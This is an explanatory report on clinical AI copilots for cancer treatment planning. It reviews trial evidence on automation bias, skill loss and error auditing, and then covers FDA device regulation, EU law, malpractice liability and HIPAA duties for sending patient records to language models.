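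Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinical officers' decision unjustified in 716 cases. Since nearly all the advice was good, the main problem must have been that clinicians used it too little. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it may partly reflect the design, since the clinical officers had already written their own plans when the alert appeared.

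Other trials suggest that doctors can fail to use good advice. Sánchez describes one in which 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) covers a rheumatology trial in which a language model certified for medical use in Europe saved doctors time on each case but did not make their diagnoses more accurate.

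### Nine physicians and 200 written cases

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, November 2026), a Google study, found a larger improvement. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 invented patients, with one physician per case. Each physician could revise the plan after seeing a recommendation from Gemini 3 Flash, which had searched the web and combined four of its own drafts.

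The share of plans that followed the guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. Fifty-one plans moved to a better grade and six to a worse one. Physicians rarely made harmful edits. They added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4.0% of cases and dropped a necessary test in 3.5% and a necessary treatment, consultation or follow-up in 0.5%.

The balance varied with how familiar the cases were:

| | Followed guidelines, alone | Followed guidelines, with AI | Plans that improved | Plans that got worse |
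|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care (95 cases) | 61% | 74% | 16 | 5 |
| Emergency and general hospital care (52 cases) | 52% | 73% | 13 | 0 |
| Specialist care (53 cases) | 30% | 60% | 22 | 1 |

Five of the six plans that got worse were in primary care, the physicians' own field. The numbers are small, but this is what we would expect from the worked example. Physicians make more errors in fields they know less well, so the copilot has more to correct and fewer good decisions to make worse. The specialist cases are more relevant to a primary care doctor preparing Alder's workup before her first oncology visit.

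The headline improvement probably overstates the benefit to patients. Most of the physicians' shortfall came from omissions, and doctors normally write short notes and spread tests over several visits. The grading penalizes omissions more than extra tests, although unnecessary tests cost money and can delay treatment. The most serious deviations, such as an unsafe dose or a missed emergency, fell only from four plans (2.0%) to two (1.0%).

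Bergamaschi and colleagues also had no group that revised its plans without AI, so some of the gain may come from taking a second look. Gemini models gave the advice, generated the cases and graded the plans. In a check on AI-written plans, the grader gave the same score as physicians 89% of the time, but the study had no such check for physician-written plans.

### Delay, missed cancers and survival

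No published prospective trial appears to have tested whether a language-model copilot that drafts cancer workups or treatment plans reduces errors, delay or deaths. *Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning* (2026), which evaluates a copilot called OncoBrain, is typical. Oncologists judged the copilot's plans for invented patients to be generally safe, and the researchers call for prospective studies of whether it changes care or outcomes. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, the only prospective study of this kind to count changed decisions, a model prompted the board to amend one of 17 decisions.

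The closest study of delay is *Computationally assisted patient finding for navigation to optimize pancreatic cancer care access* (King, John and colleagues, 2026). It used a small language model of an earlier generation to scan radiology reports at Northwell Health in New York for signs of pancreatic cancer. Each weekday, an oncologist, a coordinator and a patient navigator spent 20 to 45 minutes reviewing the flagged cases, and the navigator helped patients arrange their next steps.

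The time from scan to treatment fell from 56 days among 38 patients in January 2023 to 35 days among 33 patients in June. The time to biopsy fell from 12 days to six. Neither difference was statistically significant, and survival was similar. Waiting times did become significantly more consistent, which matters because the longest delays probably do the most harm. The patients in June also had a navigator working from the new list, so the study cannot separate the software's effect from the navigator's. Only 29 of the 71 patients received treatment within the health system.

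A much larger trial, LungIMPACT, shows that speeding up the first step can leave the total wait unchanged. On randomly chosen days, software that reads images rather than text moved suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026), analyzed 93,326 X-rays from primary care patients in England. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without prioritization. The time to diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, and the time to treatment and stage at diagnosis did not differ significantly.

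UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, reports that the software shortened the median time to a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34. Patients then waited for the same scanners, clinics and meetings as before. Similarly, a copilot that flags Alder's missing HER2 test on the first day could fail to speed up care if nobody calls the laboratory.

By contrast, Marks (2026), in *How New AI Cuts Breast Cancer Screening Time for High-Risk Women*, describes a San Francisco hospital that also changed its appointments. Software estimated cancer risk from more than 4,100 mammograms and marked 525 women as high-risk. These women could have their mammograms read immediately and any further imaging the same day. Among women who turned out to have cancer, the average wait for a biopsy fell from more than two months to under ten days. The same-day appointments probably account for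 much of the drop.

LungIMPACT also suggests how long shared errors can stay hidden. Patients with lung cancer waited a median of 38 days for a diagnosis when the software and the radiologist had both judged the X-ray abnormal. The median was 106 days when only the software had flagged it, which happened in 53 cases, and 177 days when both had judged it normal. Cancers that neither detected were probably smaller or harder to see, so the errors may not account for the whole difference. Still, a disagreement gives a hospital a reason to look again, and a second look might have led to an earlier diagnosis in those 53 cases.

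The best evidence that doctors and software can miss fewer cancers together comes from breast screening. Sánchez reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and include those missed at screening, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so the extra detection did not come with more hidden misses. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and its result may not extend to treatment plans, which are much harder to check.

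### Loss of skill

The worked example assumes that the clinician's own ability stays the same. If clinicians get less practice at planning treatment themselves, their unaided errors could rise. Suppose the first clinician's unaided errors increase from 200 to 240, and the number shared with the draft from 40 to 48. At the average rates, errors with the copilot rise from 111 to 128. The copilot would appear to help more than before, because it is compared with a clinician who has become worse. When the software is down, the clinician makes 20% more errors than before the hospital bought it.

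The main evidence for such a loss comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced software to point out possible growths. The study counted only procedures done without the software. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterward, the rate was 22.4% of 648 procedures. The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the study was not randomized, and a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

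Later evidence is mixed. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI, cites a prospective trial that found no change in skill. At Penda, the share of visits in which clinicians with the tool triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study. OpenAI takes this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes, but they may also have learned which entries trigger an alert.

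None of these studies tested whether oncologists become worse at planning treatment, which is a reasonable worry but still a hypothesis. The order of work could matter. Penda's clinicians wrote a plan before receiving criticism, which gave them practice and feedback. An oncologist who mainly edits finished drafts gets less of both.

### How a clinic can find hidden errors

A hospital that counts only edits will find few of the errors that its clinicians accepted, as the UCSF edit rates showed. It also needs to examine drafts that nobody questioned.

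The most direct way to find hidden errors is to have a second clinician reassess a random sample of cases in which the draft was accepted. In Alder's case, the second clinician sees her original record, but not the draft or the signed plan, and writes down her stage, her HER2 status, any missing tests and the first treatment. A third clinician settles any differences between these answers and the signed plan. The sample has to be random because clinicians who pick suspicious-looking cases will miss the errors that look normal.

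If such an audit finds no serious errors in 300 randomly chosen accepted drafts, the true rate could still be nearly 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a rate of 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A cancer center that signs 5,000 drafts a year could therefore have almost 50 serious errors among them. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate after an audit finds no errors is three divided by the number of drafts checked, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 drafts.

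That calculation assumes that the auditors catch every error, which they won't. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) describes a study in which researchers inserted errors, such as a wrong chemotherapy regimen, into invented discharge summaries. Cancer specialists found an average of 47.8% of them. If auditors did no better, they could find no serious errors in 300 drafts even if about 2% of drafts contained one. Careful auditing is also slow. One oncologist needed 1 hour and 35 minutes per case to verify breast cancer drafts for Almeida and colleagues, and at that rate 300 drafts would take 475 hours.

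Software could do some of this work. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of the inserted errors, but Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model that hospitals can run themselves, found only 35.6%. Auditors would still have to sort out false alarms. A strong model may also do worse on real errors than on inserted ones, because an inserted error often contradicts something else in the document. If a copilot misreads Alder's CT report, it will write a summary, stage and plan that all agree, so the auditing model also needs her original records.

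A hospital can also test its reviewers by mixing drafts with planted errors into their normal work and counting how many of the errors they catch. This gives the detection rate that the UCSF study lacked. Suppose reviewers catch 24 of 40 planted errors, or 60%, and correct 30 genuine errors in 1,000 ordinary drafts. The ordinary drafts then contained about 30 / 0.6 = 50 errors, of which about 20 got through. Because only 40 errors were planted, the number that got through could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40.

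The result also depends on which errors the hospital plants. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a test with 200 radiology reports containing common mistakes, such as confusing left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of them, a much larger share than the cancer specialists caught in the discharge summaries. A hospital that plants only obvious mistakes will overestimate its reviewers. It should also include omissions, such as a missing heart scan, and well-cited plans based on one wrong fact. The planted drafts should be for invented patients, and the software must block any order that results from them. Staff should know that the hospital plants errors, even though knowing may make them more careful than usual.

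A third method is to have clinicians record their own decisions on a random sample of cases before they see the draft. Once a panel has established the right answers, the hospital can fill in every term of the formula for its own clinicians and see whether the copilot helps them. The hospital may find that the copilot helps general oncologists but not the breast cancer specialists, and use it differently in the two clinics.

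This takes many cases, because the resistance rate can be estimated only from decisions where the clinician's own answer was right and the draft was wrong. In the worked example, these made up only 40 of 1,000 decisions. Planting errors in drafts is a quicker way to estimate the rate, as long as the clinicians record their own answers first. If the hospital collects unaided decisions every year on cases of similar difficulty, it can also see whether its clinicians are getting worse at working without the copilot.

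## When a copilot is regulated as a medical device, and who is liable

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, treats software as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016, Congress made an exception for some software that advises clinicians. A copilot that fits the exception can go on sale without FDA review of its safety or accuracy. To qualify, it must give clinicians the means to check its advice, but its maker does not have to show that clinicians actually check it.

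### The four conditions

The exception is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A software function is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. **Inputs:** it does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. **Medical information:** its purpose is to display, analyze or print information about a patient or general medical information, such as guidelines.
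3. **Recommendations:** its purpose is to support or advise a health care professional on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. **Independent review:** its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. It does not bind companies, but it indicates which products the agency is likely to pursue. FDA judges each function separately, so a product's list of missing tests can be exempt while its image reader is regulated.

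The condition on inputs separates written reports from raw data. A copilot can read the "2+" in Ruth Alder's pathology report and still be exempt, but software that measures HER2 on an image of her tissue is a device. Similarly, a program can be exempt if it lists matching drugs after a clinician enters the result of an FDA-authorized mutation test, but a program that recommends drugs based on a sequencing machine's file of genetic variants is a device.

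The exception does not cover advice for patients. If the copilot sent its list of missing tests to Alder instead of her doctor, that function would be a device, although FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk products for patients.

To help clinicians independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, FDA recommends that the maker state who should use the software and for which patients, what information it needs, and how the maker developed and validated it. The output should also show what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing data. For Alder, it would visibly note that the copilot found no second HER2 result. A maker can use another approach if it still lets the clinician review the basis for the recommendations.

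Congress also excluded from the exception any software that meets the law's criteria for class III, the highest-risk class of device. After public comment, the health secretary can bring a software function back under device law if the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What changed in January 2026

FDA's earlier guidance, from September 2022, read the exception narrowly. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it imposed conditions that the law did not contain. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compared the old and new texts. These are the changes that matter most for copilots:

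| | 2022 guidance | Guidance in force |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Made the software a device | Still fails the condition on recommendations, but FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Risk scores | Counted as a specific output, which made the software a device | FDA removed this statement and lists several risk scores among the functions it does not intend to regulate |
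| Time-critical use | Ruled out under the condition on recommendations | Weighed under independent review, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check |
| Automation bias | Discussed under recommendations | Discussed under independent review, where FDA also considers how automated the software is |
| Explaining the software | Detailed disclosures | A summary suited to the user, with the most relevant information first |

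FDA's decision not to enforce a rule is called enforcement discretion. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that enforcement discretion has the same effect for developers as an exemption for now, but FDA can withdraw it. They note that the agency made these changes without seeking public comment. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

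The correction on January 29 deleted leftover references to time-critical decisions from the discussion of recommendations, but urgency still affects whether software is regulated as a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of slides for a public briefing, gives the example of software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems. FDA would not enforce device rules against it, but if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours, it would fail the condition on independent review. Choosing Alder's first treatment is not urgent in this sense. Software that scanned her record during chemotherapy and raised an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would be a device.

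### Three copilots under the test

**A list of workup gaps with cited rules** probably qualifies for the exception. FDA's examples of exempt software include programs that match a patient's information to guidelines, rank possible diagnostic tests, or suggest a test that shows whether a cancer drug suits the patient. Color's design, with readable rules and sentences cited from the record, fits these examples well.

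Whether a copilot is regulated as a device depends on what its maker discloses as well as what it produces. FDA gives the example of a program that lists follow-up options after a mammogram. Such advice is normally exempt, but this program is a device because its maker does not adequately disclose which information it uses, how the training and validation data were composed, or which variables influenced the advice. A gap list could also fail to qualify for the exemption if its maker did not disclose its rules.

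It is less clear whether the "basis" of a recommendation includes how a language model read the record. A rule can explain why a woman under 65 should have genetic testing, but not why the model treated a 56-year-old as over 65. Showing the extracted age beside its source would probably be enough. But if the copilot wrongly omits the test, there is no recommendation for a clinician to review. FDA recognizes such omissions as a result of automation bias, yet the disclosures it recommends mostly help with advice the software does give.

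**A ranked set of regimens with sources** can also be exempt. FDA gives the similar example of a program that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. The clinician can see how the maker selected the studies, read the full reports, and find out which studies best match the patient. The program also shows the basis for the ranking and the drugs' warnings. FDA considers a similar program that ranks depression treatments to be a device because it does not provide the full study reports, identify the closest matches, or show the warnings.

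A language model would therefore need to show why one regimen ranks above another, not just cite one trial for each. Its written explanation may not be the real reason for the ranking, as research cited by Bokov and colleagues suggests. FDA does not say whether a generated explanation counts as the basis for a recommendation. A maker would have a stronger case if ordinary code ranked the regimens by a published rule, such as the order of preference in a guideline.

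Oncologists often prescribe drugs off-label, for uses that FDA has not approved. FDA accepts clinical guidelines as medical information, so a list that includes guideline-supported off-label drugs might qualify, but FDA's cancer examples don't settle whether it does.

**A single drafted plan from a model that cannot show its basis** is a device. One plan is a specific treatment output, and the clinician cannot review reasons that the software does not provide. Enforcement discretion would not apply, because it requires the software to meet every other condition. A line telling the surgeon to approve the plan before acting on it would not change this.

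A single plan with a clear basis is harder to classify. FDA does not intend to regulate a program that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, which a professional then reviews, revises and finalizes. Faruq and Deoras list this program as having "one clinically appropriate output", although such patients may well have more than one reasonable plan. If FDA is equally flexible about cancer, many single plans could fall outside device rules. On a strict reading, the rules would cover Alder's plan if surgery first and drugs first were both reasonable choices. As the National Law Review notes, FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

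A maker could avoid this problem by adding a second option, since the FDA accepts lists. The second option might satisfy the condition without making errors easier to catch. In the radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues, the list of five possible diagnoses helped doctors least.

### What FDA has yet to decide

In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by October 19. Generative AI produces text or other content and includes language models. The agency says the paper is not guidance and does not change its policy, so the January guidance still applies.

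The paper proposes judging risk on two scales, one for what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and one for how much harm a wrong output could cause. A copilot that told Alder's doctor where to find her scan report would rank low on both, while one that chose her chemotherapy and placed the order would rank high. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the scales do not show which functions are devices, or how the scales relate to the existing risk classes.

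The paper also covers agents. FDA acknowledges that some may be devices and others may not, but it doesn't propose separate rules for them. An agent that itself ordered Alder's heart scan would be hard to fit into an exception for recommendations to a professional.

FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but asks FDA to exclude software that is not legally a device from the framework. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is a priority for fiscal year 2027. Covington warns that formal policy could still take months or years. After a 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, FDA took two years to publish an action plan and longer to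 issue the main guidance.

MedTech Dive reported after the paper's release that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. If so, the copilots now in clinics rely on the exception, enforcement discretion, or nobody having challenged them. A doctor who pastes Alder's record into a general chatbot raises another problem, because device status depends on the maker's intended use, and the maker may not market the chatbot for treatment planning.

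Tools that hospitals build themselves are also hard to classify. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, for Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use. Gottlieb argues that these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

### The case for and against the exception

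Supporters of the exception can point out that doctors have always used textbooks, guidelines and colleagues' advice without FDA's involvement. A list of missing tests, with citations, is more like a reference book than a pacemaker. Premarket review also takes time and money, and cancer guidelines change often. FDA can agree to some software changes in advance, but a small company may still struggle to keep up.

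Regulation could also push doctors toward worse tools. More than half of the cancer program staff in the ACCC survey were already using AI tools that their organizations had not approved. If purpose-built copilots become scarce or expensive, some doctors will turn to general chatbots that show less of the basis for their answers. FDA clearance also would not make anyone read a draft more carefully, and it might lead a busy surgeon to think that checking is unnecessary.

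The main objection to the exception is that it relies on clinicians' review, which often fails. In one simulation, primary care doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. The legal test is whether the maker intends to enable review. FDA suggests that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can understand the basis for a recommendation, but it does not ask them to measure how many wrong drafts clinicians catch.

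The disclosures may even weaken the review. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians resisted wrong answers far less often when a citation seemed to support those answers, although the citations may not have caused the difference. If they did, the citations that help a maker qualify for the exception could also make its wrong drafts more convincing.

FDA also assumes that clinicians have enough time unless the decision is urgent. In its chemotherapy example, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. The oncologist who verified breast cancer drafts for Almeida and colleagues needed more than an hour and a half per case. Few clinics could spare that much time, so even a decision that isn't urgent can get only a brief review.

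Makers of exempt software, unlike device manufacturers, do not have to report deaths and serious injuries to FDA. Errors that match the draft are already hard to find, and without reports from other hospitals, a clinic may not learn that its copilot has a recurring fault. Gonzalez and Newberger think FDA has at times been too cautious about low-risk software, but they still question whether the new guidance puts innovation ahead of patient safety.

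The exception seems easier to justify for workup lists than for treatment plans. A doctor can quickly check most items on a list with citations, but checking a plan means repeating much of the reasoning behind it. FDA could make the exception easier to justify for plans by asking makers of treatment-planning software to publish how often clinicians catch planted errors. Such a test would be good evidence of whether the design enables review, though makers might object that the law requires only an intention to enable it.

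### Other American rules

A copilot that is not a device may still fall under other rules. Since January 2025, the federal office that certifies electronic health record software has required developers to explain to users how their predictive tools work, including the training data and validation results. The requirement does not automatically cover a copilot that a hospital buys separately. In December 2025, the office proposed removing this disclosure requirement. CTA, a technology trade group, complains that it is unclear where FDA's oversight of decision support ends and this office's begins.

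Nondiscrimination law applies to the hospital. A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act gave health care providers that receive federal funds until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from their use. Using such a trait can be lawful. For example, the clinical rule that recommends genetic testing for breast cancer patients under 65 uses age for a medical reason, but a hospital should still know that the rule uses age.

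State laws mostly concern what patients are told. Since January 2025, California has required a notice on AI-generated messages about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. This exemption is based on the same assumption about review as federal device law. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations to review the resulting records and tell patients that they use AI. A broader Texas disclosure law took effect in January 2026.

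### The European Union

European device law has no equivalent exception for advice that a clinician can review. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that a program that checks a patient's data for drug interactions and contraindications can be a medical device even though it does not act on the body. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions is generally at least class IIa, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and the highest, class III, applies if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

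All three copilots described above, including the one that lists workup gaps, would therefore probably need an outside assessment in Europe. An assessment gives patients more protection before the product reaches a clinic, but it makes simple tools slower and more expensive to introduce. The European Commission proposed loosening the classification rule in December 2025.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in medical devices that need a third-party conformity assessment. The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. American law has no general counterpart to the Act's explicit duty to design against automation bias.

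As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028. A hospital should check the current text of the Act before relying on either date.

### Who pays when a draft is wrong

If Alder's surgeon signs a plan that wrongly lists her as HER2-negative, her most likely legal claim is against the surgeon. In an American malpractice case, the patient must show that the clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard is roughly what a reasonably careful clinician in the same field would have done. A copilot's recommendation can help explain a decision, but it does not replace that standard.

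The surgeon would have a weak defense here because Alder's pathology report said "2+" and a careful surgeon would have looked for the second result. The defense would be stronger if the outside laboratory had reported the wrong result and the copilot had copied it accurately, because even a careful review of her record might not have revealed the mistake.

Overriding good advice is also risky. Suppose the copilot flags the missing HER2 test, the surgeon dismisses the warning, and Alder receives the wrong treatment. The software's log would show that the surgeon had been warned. Rejecting advice is not negligent in itself, and a surgeon who recorded a sound reason would have a much stronger defense. Clinicians who worry about such logs may start accepting questionable advice because agreeing looks safer. That would lower the resistance rate and leave patients less protected when the copilot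 is wrong.

Proving that the error caused harm can be the hardest part. By Hanna and colleagues' figures, a four-week delay in breast cancer surgery raises deaths from 12 to about 13 per 100 patients. If a delayed patient died, the chance that the delay caused the death would be roughly one in 13. A twelve-week delay raises deaths to about 15 per 100, so the chance would be one in five. Courts usually require proof that the error more likely than not caused the harm, although some states compensate patients for a lost chance of survival. A patient who received the wrong drugs might have a stronger case than one who only waited longer.

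Hospitals are generally liable for the negligence of clinicians they employ. A patient could also claim that the hospital itself was careless in choosing, configuring or monitoring the copilot. If a hospital added a local rule that accidentally removed heart scans before treatment with HER2-targeted drugs, the hospital would be largely at fault. It might also be largely at fault if clinicians missed an error because it gave them too little time to review each draft.

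The vendor is harder to sue. A patient might argue that the copilot had a defective design or lacked adequate warnings, but American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product under product liability law. The vendor would also answer that a trained clinician made the final decision. Its contract may make the hospital responsible for checking every output. That term does not necessarily defeat a patient's claim, but it can determine whether the vendor or the hospital ultimately pays.

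A copilot's device status affects whether these claims can proceed. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed premarket approval, FDA's strictest review. Most devices go through a lighter process, and *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) lets patients bring more claims over those. The maker of an exempt copilot avoids FDA review but cannot use FDA approval as a defense.

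No American court appears to have published a decision on who is liable when a clinician follows an incorrect treatment plan drafted by a language model. Two other cases suggest how the arguments might go. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim that the design of a hospital's ordering software had contributed to a patient's brain injury after surgery. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court allowed product liability claims over a companion chatbot to proceed. Neither decision settled who was liable, and in the chatbot case, no clinician reviewed the software's output before it reached the user.

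The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so claims against the clinician or hospital still depend mainly on national law.

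Lawsuits can compensate some patients, but only for errors that somebody discovers. If every later document repeats the misread HER2 status, Alder and her lawyer may never have a reason to look for the original report.

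## What HIPAA requires when patient records go to a model

Before a copilot can draft Ruth Alder's plan, her hospital usually has to send her record to another company's computers. The main federal law on this is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the detailed rules, and its Office for Civil Rights enforces them. The rules cover protected health information, meaning health data that someone could link to a particular person.

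HIPAA regulates how patient data is handled, but it doesn't require the model's advice to be correct. The companies handling Alder's record could encrypt it, log every access and delete their copies on time, and the draft could still wrongly list her as HER2-negative.

### From the hospital to the model and back

An organization's duties under HIPAA depend on whether it is a covered entity or a business associate. Federal regulations (45 CFR 160.103) define a covered entity as a health plan, a clearinghouse that converts billing data, or a provider that bills electronically. A business associate is an outside company that handles protected health information on a covered entity's behalf, or a subcontractor that handles it for that company.

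Suppose Alder's hospital buys a copilot from a software company, which pays a model supplier to run the language model:

| Step | Role of the recipient | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| The outside laboratory sends its report to the hospital | Covered entity | The laboratory may share it for treatment without Alder's authorization |
| The hospital sends her record to the copilot company | Business associate | The hospital signs a contract first and sends only what the task needs |
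| The copilot company sends text to the model supplier | Business associate (subcontractor) | The copilot company signs a second contract with the same restrictions |
| The draft comes back to the hospital | Covered entity | The hospital controls and logs access to it |
| The hospital asks the insurer to approve treatment | Covered entity | The hospital sends only what the insurer needs |

Section 164.506 lets providers use and share records for treatment, including consultations and referrals, without the patient's written authorization. The same permission applies when the hospital hires a company to help. Alder may ask the hospital to keep her record out of the copilot, but HIPAA generally allows the hospital to refuse.

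A company's role depends on the work it is doing. Color runs its own clinic, so it is probably a covered entity when its doctors treat a patient and a business associate when it processes a hospital's records. Under HHS's guidance on cloud computing, a company that stores encrypted records is a business associate even if it has no key to read them.

If the hospital uses the draft to make decisions about Alder, she can probably get a copy along with the rest of her record. Hospitals now have 30 days to answer such requests. A new rule cuts this to 15 days, with one possible 30-day extension (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). The rule takes effect on January 19, 2027 (Government Accountability Office, *Department of Health and Human Services*), and hospitals then have 180 days, until mid-July, to comply.

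Alder could then compare the draft with the original pathology report and ask the hospital to correct the HER2 status. Section 164.526 gives patients this right to request a correction. It is the nearest thing in HIPAA to a check on a record's accuracy, but it helps only if the patient notices the mistake.

### How much of the record the hospital may send

Section 164.502(b) requires organizations to use, share or request only the minimum information necessary for the purpose. The limit does not apply when one provider sends records to another for treatment, so the laboratory does not have to trim its report for Alder's surgeon. Because a software company is not a health care provider, the safer reading is that the limit applies when the hospital sends Alder's record to the copilot company, even for treatment.

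The hospital may still send the whole record if it can justify doing so, as it often can for a treatment plan. If it sent only the past year's notes, the copilot would have no record of a blood clot from ten years ago, which would be a reason to question tamoxifen. A request for insurance approval of a heart scan needs much less, and the hospital would struggle to justify a copilot that attaches the full chart to every request.

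In 2021, HHS proposed removing the limit for some work coordinating an individual patient's care. Hospitals should check the final rule before relying on that exemption.

### What the contract must say

The contract between a covered entity and a business associate, usually called a business associate agreement, must meet the requirements of section 164.504(e). The company has to:

- use and disclose the information only as the contract or the law allows;
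- protect it and follow the Security Rule, HIPAA's rules for electronic records;
- report breaches and any use that the contract does not allow;
- hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions;
- help the hospital answer patients' requests for copies and corrections;
- open its relevant records to HHS;
- return or destroy the information when the contract ends, if feasible.

The contract must also let the hospital end the arrangement if the company seriously violates the contract's terms. Business associates answer directly to HHS for many of these duties, so a company cannot avoid them by claiming that the hospital is responsible.

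HIPAA leaves hospitals and suppliers to negotiate many of the terms that matter for a copilot. It does not require the contract to name the model, specify how long the supplier keeps prompts, or provide for notice before the model changes. Changing the model can alter the drafts without affecting privacy, so a hospital that wants time to retest the copilot has to ask for it.

### Security, access logs and breach notice

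Under the Security Rule, the hospital and its business associates must analyze the risks to their electronic patient records, control who can open them, and keep and review logs of activity. If a copilot opens every chart through one shared account, the hospital's log may show that "copilot" read a patient's record but not which employee asked it to. The software should pass the user's identity along with each request.

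A hospital could also use the same log to study its reviews, for example by checking whether the surgeon opened the original pathology report before signing the draft. Opening the report does not prove that the surgeon read it, but a surgeon who never opened it could not have checked the draft against it in the system the log covers.

If someone obtains unencrypted records without permission, HIPAA presumes a breach unless the organization can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The hospital must notify affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must also notify HHS within the same period.

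The deadlines can add up. If the model supplier, the copilot company and the hospital each take the full 60 days, Alder could learn of the breach six months after the supplier did. The hospital's 60 days can start earlier if the company is legally its agent. A contract can prevent this delay by requiring notice within a few days.

HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025. The current rule lets an organization forgo encryption if it documents why encryption is not reasonable and uses a suitable alternative. The proposal would make encryption and multifactor login mandatory, with limited exceptions, and require an inventory of the technology that handles patient records. HHS wrote in the proposal that HIPAA already protects patient information in the AI training data and prediction models that regulated organizations hold, and that it expected these organizations to include AI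 tools in their risk analyses.

The proposal is not law. HHS has moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the proposal as a long-term action, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). The law firm Clark Hill explains in *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) that such dates are planning estimates and that the existing rule remains in force. The EHR Association, which represents makers of record software, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the proposal would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any.

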